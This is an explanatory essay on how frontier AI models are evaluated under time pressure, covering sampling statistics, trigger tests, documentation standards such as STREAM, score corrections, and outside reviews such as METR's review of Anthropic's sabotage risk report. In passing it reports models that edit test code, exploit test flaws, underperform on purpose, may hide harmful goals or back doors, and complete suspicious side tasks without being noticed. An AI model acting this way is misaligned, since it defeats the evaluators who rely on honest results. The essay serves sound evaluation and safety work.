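Neither of Anthropic's reasons covers an honest mistake. METR's accidental penalty inflated some time horizons by up to 20%, and a model that hastily edits test code could easily introduce a similar fault. Evaluators can guard against both problems by keeping a copy of the grader from before the model's changes, scoring the same saved transcripts with the old and new versions, and having a person look at every answer whose score changed. They should also rerun the reference solutions. A change that affects only the new model's future runs could still get past these checks, so someone who understands the code also has to approve each change.

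It is unclear whether Anthropic later changed the practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has no section on time pressure, but that doesn't show the company stopped using its models this way. The card does include a section with Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour.

### Light tests that trigger full ones

Evaluators can save time by running a short test often and the full set of tests only when the short one gives a worrying result or a release is near. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run light tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before they put it on the market. The light tests can be automated and don't have to meet the chapter's standards of rigour. Developers choose and justify the trigger points for these tests themselves.

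METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such trigger points. METR wrote it as a template for an imaginary developer, not as a recommendation. The developer runs a light test each time effective compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. In the earlier example, testing at every fourfold increase in compute detected only half of the warning signs in time. Testing at every doubling would detect all of them, though sometimes only just before the dangerous ability appeared.

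How well this works depends on how low evaluators set the trigger. Suppose the light test has 20 independent tasks. A model that evaluators should worry about passes 40% of such tasks on average, and a harmless one passes 10%:

| Result that triggers the full test | Chance of missing the worrying model | Chance of testing the harmless model in full |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more tasks passed | 1.6% | 13% |
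| 6 or more tasks passed | 13% | 1.1% |

An unnecessary full test takes some weeks of work, but skipping a necessary one could put a dangerous model into use, so the lower trigger is usually the better choice. It doesn't help if the 20 tasks, like the fifty website challenges, leave out what the model is good at.

Light tests also stop saving time as models improve and saturate them, because every new model then triggers the full assessment. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity tests, including Cybench, where the model solved practically every task within 30 attempts.

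### Fewer questions, or better chosen ones

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and there is time for only 100, evaluators can draw 100 at random. They lose precision. For a model that scores 70%, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*)

For a model that scores 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points on a subset of *n* = 100 questions and about 3 on the full benchmark of 1,000. If the developer's limit is 75%, the full benchmark shows that the model is below it, with an interval from 67% to 73%, but the subset's interval of 61% to 79% includes the limit. Evaluators have to quadruple the number of questions to halve the margin.

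The draw has to be random because the first 100 questions in a file may all cover one subject, and the 100 that run fastest may be the easiest. If the benchmark covers several subjects, evaluators can draw the same share from each.

Evaluators comparing two models should give both the same questions. Suppose two models each score around 70% on a set of 100 questions but get different results on 20 of them. The margin of error on the difference between their scores is then about 9 points. If each model got a separate random set of 100 questions, the margin would be about 13 points, because one set might happen to be easier.

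Evaluators can learn more from each question by choosing it according to the model's earlier answers, as some university admission tests do with candidates. They need a difficulty estimate for every question, for example from a mixed model like the one described earlier. They start with a question of medium difficulty and estimate the model's ability from the answer. Then they pick the question that the model should have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, update the ability estimate, and repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

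A question is most informative when its result is hard to predict. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the information one question provides about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance and 0.0475 at 95%. Twenty questions at 50% therefore provide as much information as about 105 at 95%.

Adaptive testing is riskier for a new AI model than for a new student. The questions' difficulty ratings are based on older models' results, and a new model may have different strengths. Adaptive testing also gives the strongest models the hardest questions, which are more likely to be broken, as in SWE-bench Verified. If the test counts failures on a few broken questions as genuine, it can badly underestimate a strong model.

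Adaptive testing may not save time when tasks are long. Evaluators can run a hundred tasks in parallel overnight, but an adaptive test requires them to wait for each result before choosing the next task. If each attempt takes 15 hours, ten tasks in a row take more than six days. Choosing tasks in small batches is a reasonable compromise.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

When evaluators don't have time to run the hazard test, they can predict its result from benchmarks they have already run, using the relation between those benchmarks and the hazard test in earlier models. Suppose the errors in past predictions had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A predicted score of 40% then has a 95% interval of about 28% to 52%, provided the new model follows the same pattern as the earlier ones.

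That condition is the method's weakness, because evaluators test a new model largely to find out whether it departs from the pattern. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the 80.9% of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. But on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 68.8%, and its predecessor scored 37.6%. Someone predicting the puzzle score from the coding score would have expected no change. A prediction from many benchmarks would probably have done better, but it could still miss a jump in one narrow ability.

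Predictions are more useful as a check on a test than as a replacement for it. METR's example framework asks developers to tell evaluators whether a model's capabilities broadly match what trends and scaling laws predicted. If evaluators write down a predicted score before they run the test, they can spend their remaining time investigating any large difference between the predicted and actual scores. A score far above the prediction may come from leaked answers or a real jump in ability, while a score far below it may come from a broken harness, refusals or deliberate underperformance.

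### Comparison with an earlier model

A developer may also argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.8. It tested the model on biology, cybersecurity and automated research, and concluded that its capabilities fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic had already published an assessment of the more capable Mythos Preview, it judged that Opus 4.8 did not change its overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's policy requires a new public risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed.

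This is a sensible use of earlier work, because it is easier to show that one model is weaker than another than to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. But capability is only one part of risk, and a weaker model may cause more harm if many more people can use it. Anthropic called Opus 4.8 the most capable model it had released for general access, so it separately assessed the extra risks that general access brings.

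The standard of comparison can also change. Between the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cards, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to concern models that could significantly help people make such weapons, and now concerns models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic considers this a clarification and says its earlier arguments still hold, but a reader who relies on a comparison with an older model should check that both assessments used the same definition.

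The method fails when each new model is slightly better than the last and the developer compares it only with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a developer fully tests a model that scores 30% on a hazard test. Each of the next four models is really 5 points better than the one before. For each comparison, the developer gives each of the two models its own random set of 100 questions, and it orders a full assessment only if the difference is statistically significant:

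| Model | True score | Chance of a significant difference from the predecessor | Chance of a significant difference from the fully tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tested | 30% | – | – |
| First successor | 35% | 12% | 12% |
| Second | 40% | 11% | 32% |
| Third | 45% | 11% | 60% |
| Fourth | 50% | 11% | 84% |

If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, there is about a 60% chance that none of the four comparisons triggers a full assessment, even though the fourth model scores 20 points higher than the last fully tested one. If the limit was 45%, the developer would then have passed it without noticing. Comparing the fourth model directly with the fully tested one would reveal the change 84% of the time. Developers should therefore always compare a new model with the last one they tested in full. They should also set the largest increase they would tolerate and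 check that the whole interval for the difference is below it, because a difference that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too small.

The European code partly prevents such a chain. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if the developer expects no new kinds of risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks within a negligible margin of error, and the developer knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. A model that skipped the full assessment because it resembled an older one can't become the next reference. The exception for older models matters less each year, since few new models from leading developers score as low as those did.

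Under the code, developers must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors, but they may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Developers initially decide which increases are minor. A model with only minor increases doesn't need tests by independent outside evaluators, so a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to claim that its model's increases are minor.

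### Work to finish before the model arrives

Much of what evaluators do in the final week doesn't require the new model. They can use an older model to check the tasks, the grader, the environment, the statistics and the layout of the final report. If the tool reproduces the older model's known score, a strange result from the new model is less likely to be a fault in the tool. Writing the analysis code in advance also reduces the temptation to let the new model write it.

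Evaluators can also send the developer a list of questions before getting access. METR's example framework includes many that would save days of trial and error, such as whether the model tends to exploit flaws in tests, whether its results depend on a special tool format, and which reasoning effort works best. The highest effort isn't always best. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort but 62.7% at the next lower setting. An evaluator with time for only one run might well have chosen maximum effort and recorded the lower score.

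Finding outside evaluators takes time. The European code's example of a reasonable search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is as long as the suggested test itself. A developer who starts looking only when the model is ready will spend the time scheduled for testing on the search. In METR's example, the people who review the conclusions get at least as much information, staff and time as the evaluators had, so the developer also has to name them early and let them start before the tests end.

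Evaluators should also write and date an analysis plan before the model arrives, a practice that researchers in medicine and psychology call preregistration. The plan states which claim the test should support, which tasks and settings the evaluators will use, how many attempts they will make, how they will count crashes and cheating, and what result would count as reaching the limit. The European code already calls for developers to define risk levels in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the benefit is that companies must decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. A dated plan applies the same idea to the details of the test.

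The plan needs a stopping rule, because evaluators under pressure will look at early results. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the limit. A single test at the end would wrongly find a significant difference from the limit 5% of the time. If evaluators look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, this happens about 14% of the time. They can keep the total at 5% by lowering the significance threshold to about 1.6% at each look. There is no statistical reason to wait after a confirmed success at a truly dangerous task, because that success can immediately establish that the model has the capability.

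Evaluators should also plan for running out of time. If they run the tasks in random order, the tasks they have started when time runs out are a fair sample of the whole set, but the finished ones include too many short tasks. Suppose evaluators start 20 tasks, 12 finish, and the model passes 9 of those. It passed 75% of the finished tasks, but its success rate for all 20 could be from 45% to 85%, depending on the 8 that were still running. The report should give that range.

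### Labels, expiry dates and the checks to keep

An estimate made in a few days can still be useful if readers know what it leaves out. Evaluators should therefore call it preliminary next to the number itself, because people will copy the number without the surrounding text. They should also state which planned checks are missing, which way the missing checks would probably move the result, and which decision the estimate can support. Here is an invented example:

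> This preliminary estimate is dated 12 March. The model answered 70 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly (95% interval: 61% to 79%). We used one harness and read all 30 failures. We did not give the model tools or train it further, so its ability may be higher than this. The estimate supports access for 200 vetted testers but not a public release. It expires on 9 April, or earlier if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

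An estimate needs an expiry date because people find better ways to use a finished model. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Without an expiry date, a preliminary estimate also tends to become permanent, because evaluators move on to the next model after release.

Existing rules give developers fairly long periods to complete or repeat assessments. If a reference model loses its status under the European code, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. In METR's example, the developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. Six months may be acceptable for a complete estimate, but a preliminary one should expire much sooner. Anthropic published at least four system cards in less than four months, so a model could have been replaced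 before anyone finished testing it. Four weeks seems reasonable for most automated tests, and the estimate should expire immediately if access to the model widens.

Final estimates need corrections too. In the month after publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic improved its detection of cheating and lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%. It also lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by about a quarter of a point each. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, it corrected the limit stated for one test condition from one million tokens (fragments of text) to unlimited. None of these changes would affect a release decision, but Anthropic listed each one with its date at the front of the relevant card. Readers need such a list even more when an estimate is preliminary.

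Some checks are too cheap and too important to drop, however short the time:

- Evaluators run the connection test from inside the test environment.
- They run a reference solution and an agent that does nothing in the same environment shortly before the test.
- They confirm that they have the right version of the model and that it isn't faulty.
- A person reads a sample of the failures and successes, and every success on a task that would be dangerous in real life.
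- Evaluators record the exact version of the model, tasks, harness and grader.
- A person who understands the test code approves any change that an AI model made to it.

Most of these checks take minutes or hours. They catch faults that can make a score meaningless and that no later statistical correction can repair. When time is short, it is better to use fewer questions and accept a wider interval than to skip the checks, because readers can see the lost precision in the result.

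Elicitation is harder to shorten safely. If evaluators spend two days on it instead of two weeks, the score may be too low by an unknown amount, and the confidence interval won't reflect that error. This makes it especially hard to rule out a capability quickly.

### A fixed minimum period or continuous testing

One response to shortened testing is to guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time. Everyone can see whether a developer kept to the minimum, and evaluators don't have to argue for more time as a launch date approaches. Outside evaluators benefit most, because they can't start until the developer gives them access.

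The number of days is a crude measure of how much work evaluators can do, though. Twenty business days with slow access and a small computing budget may allow less testing than five with good access. The same period may be too long for a minor update and too short for a new kind of hazard. Four weeks would have covered only half of the eight-week laboratory trial. A developer could also start the waiting period with an early version and keep training the model. A waiting period before public release also offers no protection from a model that the company's own staff are already using.

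Continuous testing during training covers that gap and spreads the work over months. Anthropic tested several snapshots (copies saved at different points in training) of Claude Opus 4.6, including some without safeguards. Its final assessment used all their scores, and many of its results for dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This is cautious because an attacker can't use a snapshot that Anthropic never released.

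But early tests can't replace a test of the finished model. Anthropic found that the snapshots had different strengths: some were better at biology, others at cybersecurity or autonomous work. The final phases of training can therefore change the abilities that evaluators measured a month earlier. Repeated testing also gives developers more chances to tune a model to the tests, even unintentionally. And the company's own staff do most of this early testing, because developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to unfinished models.

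The European code asks for light tests throughout and a full assessment before release, which seems right. Evaluators can also use the results of the light tests to decide where to look later. The minimum testing period should begin when evaluators have working access to the version that the developer intends to release, and start again if the developer changes that version substantially. Its length should depend on the slowest check needed for the release decision. A new model that resembles a fully tested one might need a few days of comparison. A developer that wants to claim that a more capable model would not help novices in a laboratory may need several months of testing. If it can't wait that long, it has to release the model with safeguards that don't depend on that claim.

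## Documentation and outside review

Outsiders can judge a developer's claims about a model only from what the developer has written down. The developer's own staff may soon have to rely on the same records. If someone finds a fault in a grader six months after the tests, they have to work out which published scores it affected, and the people who ran the tests may have left.

### Three separate records

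Evaluators should keep three separate records, because each has different readers and changes at a different rate. The tool's file describes the tool and lasts as long as the tool does. The run record describes one test of one model and should not change afterward. The public report draws on both to explain a conclusion to outsiders.

For the invented tool with fifty hacking challenges, the tool's file might look like this:

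| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compares versions of a model at breaking into websites. It can't rule out a wider ability to carry out cyberattacks. |
| Specification | 50 websites with one hidden flag each. The model gets a command line, no internet access and at most four hours per attempt. A program compares the submitted text with the flag. |
| Checks passed | 2 March, version 1.0.1: the reference solution captured 50 flags, and an agent that does nothing captured none. The grader rejected 100 nearly correct flags. Every attempt to reach an outside address failed. |
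| Checks failed | 20 March, validation: a model that scored 16% broke into 7 of 12 replica company networks. |
| Known limits | No memory errors, no attacks through a company's staff, no defenders who respond. |
| Versions | 1.0.1 accepts flags followed by a space, which 1.0.0 rejected. 2.0.0 will add compiled programs, and its scores won't be comparable with earlier ones. |
| Responsible | One named engineer approves every change. |

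Developers will be most tempted to leave out failed checks, which release committees most need to know about. In the International Network's version numbering, the first number changes when evaluators redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug.

The International Network wants evaluators' run records to include the full logs of the tested model and of any language model that graded it, along with the model version, provider, code commit and settings. Each log should be labeled as debugging, tuning or final test, so that nobody later mistakes a lucky debugging run for a final result. Evaluators should also record the settings they discarded, so that readers can tell whether the reported prompt was the only one tried or the best of twenty.

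The records are most useful when they refer to one another. Suppose the public report lists the run behind every score, and every run record includes the version of the tool. If someone discovers that version 1.0.0 rejected correct flags, the evaluators can search the run records to find every affected score. If they kept the submitted answers, they can rescore them in minutes without running any model again.

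Even a detailed system card can leave it unclear which version of a model produced a score. In its February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic says it tested the final version of the model unless otherwise specified. But as with Opus 4.6, many of the results for dangerous capabilities come from the highest-scoring snapshot. Readers need the snapshot's name beside each of these scores to compare it with the next model's.

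### What STREAM asks a developer to publish

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the public report. They published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological hazards, and it has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
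|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The hazard and the kind of attacker, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agree |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and budgets |
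| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people scored and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as one set of questions for tests graded by people and another for tests graded by a language model. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and adding the further details raises this to a full point. Only information in the report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that readers would have to look up in the benchmark's original paper.

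The criterion on ruling a capability in or out covers which scores would be strong evidence either way, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on questions about laboratory problems. The questions are multiple-choice and probably easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% is unlikely to have expert skill, and the developer can rule the capability out. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of expert skill, so the developer can't rule the capability in without further tests.

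A separate criterion concerns the overall conclusion. The developer has to state what evidence would have falsified it, and whether it registered those conditions in advance with a credible third party. In the sample text, the developer would have raised the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions had been met:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
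- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- At least four scenarios in internal tests show a major increase in threat.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards before release.

Without such a list, a developer can explain away each bad result separately. It can call the benchmark too academic, the uplift study too small and the red-teamers unusually skilled, without saying how many bad results would be too many. Developers may still change their interpretation after seeing the results, but McCaslin and colleagues expect them to acknowledge the change.

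STREAM also calls for developers to report how long the responsible team had to consider the results before release. In the sample text, the team discusses them for two weeks, and the developer releases the model ten days later. The standard sets no minimum, so a developer that reported allowing only two days would get full credit for this item. The information is still useful because readers have less reason to trust a complicated judgement made in a hurry.

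The same limitation applies to the whole standard. McCaslin and colleagues grade how well a developer reports its tests, and they warn that a report can comply even if the tests were badly flawed, as long as readers could discover the flaws from the report. The scoring also gives every criterion the same weight. Omitting the number of questions lowers the score as much as omitting the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion, although the second omission is far more serious. A list of the missing items is therefore more informative than a total score.

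### Three model reports compared with the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. For most benchmarks, two analysts graded the report independently, then all three analysts met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

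| Model report | Criteria at least partly met for its best-documented test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied | 55% |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Documentation also varied within a report. For another of OpenAI's tests, which used long questions on biological risk, the o3 report at least partly met only 8 of 22 criteria. Yet for 16 of 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues found at least one test whose documentation met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of these they found one that met it fully. A developer could therefore improve its report considerably by copying what its competitors already do.

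Missing details can change what readers conclude. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later gave both models a version that requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing the two models, but a reader of the o3 report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI stated which version it used, and it could hardly have compared that version with SecureBio's recommended method, which had not yet been published. But it could have warned that the easier format might no longer separate strong models.

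Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The human scores make a large difference to how the results are interpreted, but the virology comparison is weak because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to find every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this in a note to their chart.

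No report met any of the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Developers may have worried about revealing dangerous information or letting the questions leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, and that publishing one question contaminates training data very little.

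These results come from three reports that predate the standard. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and other people might grade the same reports differently. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed and recommended repeating the comparison as new models appeared.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) takes a broader approach and audits public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its framework combines benchmark descriptions with data from individual runs, and presents them differently to different kinds of reader. It is deliberately permissive and has no pass-or-fail checklist. It computes its signals from existing sources, whereas Reed and colleagues read each report closely. The broader method can show which fields developers usually leave empty, but a person still has to judge whether a paragraph about elicitation is good enough.

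### Official guidance and its legal force

Three official documents address some of the same topics as STREAM. NIST published its voluntary draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's *Best Practice* still linked to the draft in July.

| Document | Legal force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | None | The quality of the tests, other hazards, red-teaming and uplift studies |
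| NIST AI 800-2 | None, and a draft | Every kind of test except automated benchmarks |
| *Best Practice* | None | How to build tests or interpret results, most advice on agents, red-teaming and uplift studies |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but it helps developers comply with the binding AI Act | Detailed instructions for many tests, and full publication of the results |

The two official guides complement each other fairly well. *Best Practice* excludes the interpretation of results, while NIST devotes one of its draft's three parts to analysing and reporting them. *Best Practice* is more useful on elicitation, and it addresses outside evaluators in particular. Neither would much help a committee that has to combine a benchmark score, a red-team report and an uplift study into one decision.

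The International Network notes that the European Union's code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (safety chapter, Appendix 3). An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the test conditions and doesn't come from a fault in the method. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

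Internal validity and reproducibility depend mostly on verification and good run records. External validity is much harder to demonstrate, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. Signatories send their full model reports to the Commission's AI Office and may publish a shortened version without sensitive details. STREAM remains useful in Europe because it concerns what the public can read.

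### Corrections are part of the record

A public report also has to record how its numbers changed. On 6 March 2026, 17 days after publishing the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic corrected the model's scores on BrowseComp, the test of web research. A better detection program had found answers that the model reached in an unintended way, and Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the card:

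| Configuration | Old score | Flagged answers | What Anthropic did | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 82.62% | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the problems again; 5 answers were still correct | 82.07% |
| One agent | 74.72% | 9 | Marked all 9 wrong without running them again | 74.01% |

The entry is short but detailed enough for readers to check the arithmetic. Nine answers lowered the single-agent score by 0.71 percentage points, which implies a test of about 1,270 questions. If the score for several agents covers the same questions, losing 6 of the 11 flagged answers should have lowered it by about 0.47 points. It fell by 0.55 points, or 7 answers. Perhaps the new run changed one other answer, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

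The example shows why developers should publish the number of changed answers along with the old and new scores, even though one answer doesn't matter for any decision. If Anthropic had replaced the scores without comment, nobody outside the company could have noticed the discrepancy.

Anthropic also treated the two configurations differently. If it had marked all 11 answers from the group of agents wrong, that score would have been about 81.8%. If it had rerun the nine single-agent problems and the model had solved the same share of them, the single-agent score would have been about 74.3%. Part of the gap between the corrected scores therefore comes from the correction method. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so its results for other amounts of computing may still include some unintended solutions. It states both facts in the changelog, so readers can allow for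 them.

Corrections should cover conclusions as well as scores. The corrected card still has the name "Sonnet Opus 4.6", a mix of two model names, in the sentence where Anthropic concludes that the model is below its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The surrounding text makes the meaning clear, but a sentence that justifies a release should be checked at least as carefully as a score for web research.

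For each correction, a good changelog gives the date, the old and new values, the reason, the number of results that changed and any related results that nobody rechecked. It should also state whether the correction affects the release decision, so readers don't have to work it out themselves. If it doesn't, one sentence is enough.

### What an outside reviewer can check

Even a complete report leaves readers dependent on the developer's account, so some developers let outsiders see more. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is one example. It examines Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding back doors in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

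METR read the report without the five redactions in the public version. It also saw a draft review by an Anthropic team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. In addition, METR used published material and its own earlier measurements of Claude models. It then rated 15 of Anthropic's claims:

| Question about each claim | METR's ratings |
|---|---|
| Do the reasoning and analysis support it? | Sufficient for 7, significant issues with 8 |
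| Does Anthropic present the evidence clearly and adequately? | Sufficient for 14, not applicable to 1 |
| Does METR agree with it? | Agrees with 9, mostly agrees with 5, uncertain about 1 |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found the argument for it weaker than Anthropic did. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the evidence. It had also seen some minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and suspected there might be more.

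Its second major disagreement concerned capability. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone was a small survey of its own employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably detect a worrying new ability, and wanted testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. It also pointed out that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would have counted against its conclusion. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in all three reports from 2025.

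One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, measures how well a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. During the review, Anthropic also told METR privately, but did not say in the system card, that its experiments with this test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

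That response was reasonable, but it shows a limit of this kind of review. METR worked largely from documents, answers and measurements it had made for other purposes. A reviewer with such evidence can find a gap in an argument, but will often learn of a broken test only if the developer mentions it. To look for faults independently, reviewers need the logs, the test code and enough access to rerun a sample of the tasks.

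Private answers can also make a published rating hard to interpret. METR at first saw a significant problem with the information about Anthropic's training environments, which Anthropic had scanned for incentives to seek power. Anthropic then told METR privately about further scans and human checks. It also told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of the environments, though a basic human review had found nothing more worrying in them. METR then reduced its objection to a minor one. People who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have had that reassurance. METR marks where private information influenced its opinion, and other reviewers should do the same.

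The review came after release, so it couldn't serve as a check on the decision to release the model. METR acknowledges that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model. A review after release can still correct the record and improve the next assessment.

### Secrecy and attestation

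Developers have two good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of a biological test may help someone build a weapon or get past the model's safeguards, and published questions end up in training data, which spoils the test. McCaslin and colleagues accept both concerns and suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report in their place. STREAM then gives full credit for the omitted details.

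A statement about outside review has to be specific to be useful. "An independent expert reviewed our elicitation" could describe an hour's conversation. The statement should name the reviewer and include what they saw, what they checked, what the developer refused to show them, and whether they disagree with anything.

METR's treatment of the redactions is a good model. Anthropic had said that four of the five protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR reported that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that it would have described the safety redaction as also protecting operational security. It judged that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have revealed part of one passage with little harm. Outsiders can't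 confirm these judgments, but they know that someone with access to the redacted text considered each redaction.

Confidentiality doesn't justify hiding every inconvenient detail. Telling the public that the SHADE-Arena result was probably too high would hardly have helped an attacker, so it should have been noted in a changelog.

Evaluators can also protect their tests from developers. SecureBio doesn't share the solutions to its private tasks, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't work out which tasks to improve on. It also forbids developers to train on its tests, and it adds unique strings of text to the tests so that leaked material is easier to find. Government evaluators have a similar interest in private questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale AI developed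 with a centre at NIST. Scale's Max Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely available ones.

When test questions are private, outsiders have little chance of finding errors in them. Such errors can be common; Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. Evaluators who keep their questions private should let a second group of experts check them under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the share found to be faulty.

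### How independent are the evaluators?

A third party's approval means little if withholding it would put the third party's future work at risk. Before release, a developer can usually decide who tests its model, for how long and under what conditions. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to the next model, and a small organisation may depend on that access for its reputation and research. This pressure can influence even an honest evaluator, for example when it decides whether to call a problem "minor" or "significant".

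Publishing the terms of access helps readers judge how serious the limits on an outside review are. SecureBio reports that it had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content turned off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on the tests of biological knowledge, while its results on longer tasks with tools were strong but less conclusive. Readers can tell from the dates that SecureBio had time for automated tests but not for a laboratory trial. SecureBio also reserves the right to decline work if the protections against misuse are inadequate, and to publish independent reports where disclosure is appropriate.

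METR's published disagreements are some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access, because METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after a damaging finding, since METR reported no critical issues and agreed with the main conclusion.

Government evaluators depend less on any one company. In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) reports that the centre at NIST, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide the kind of access that a credible attestation requires. They allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none.

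The centre also evaluates models from companies outside these agreements. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI lists the developer's own results as a separate source from its independent tests, and describes CAISI's benchmarks and set-up in appendices. Readers can therefore tell which results came from Z.ai and which from CAISI. Every system card that includes outside results should make the same distinction.

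But a government evaluator faces other pressures. Edwards reports that the centre renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI plan. A government that wants its country's companies to succeed may not welcome a damaging result about one of them, and the public can't check tests in classified settings. Having several evaluators with different sources of funding and access is therefore better than relying on one official body.

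Some rules are meant to make outside evaluation less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The EU code requires developers who sign it to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. It may also do without them if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified, but then it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

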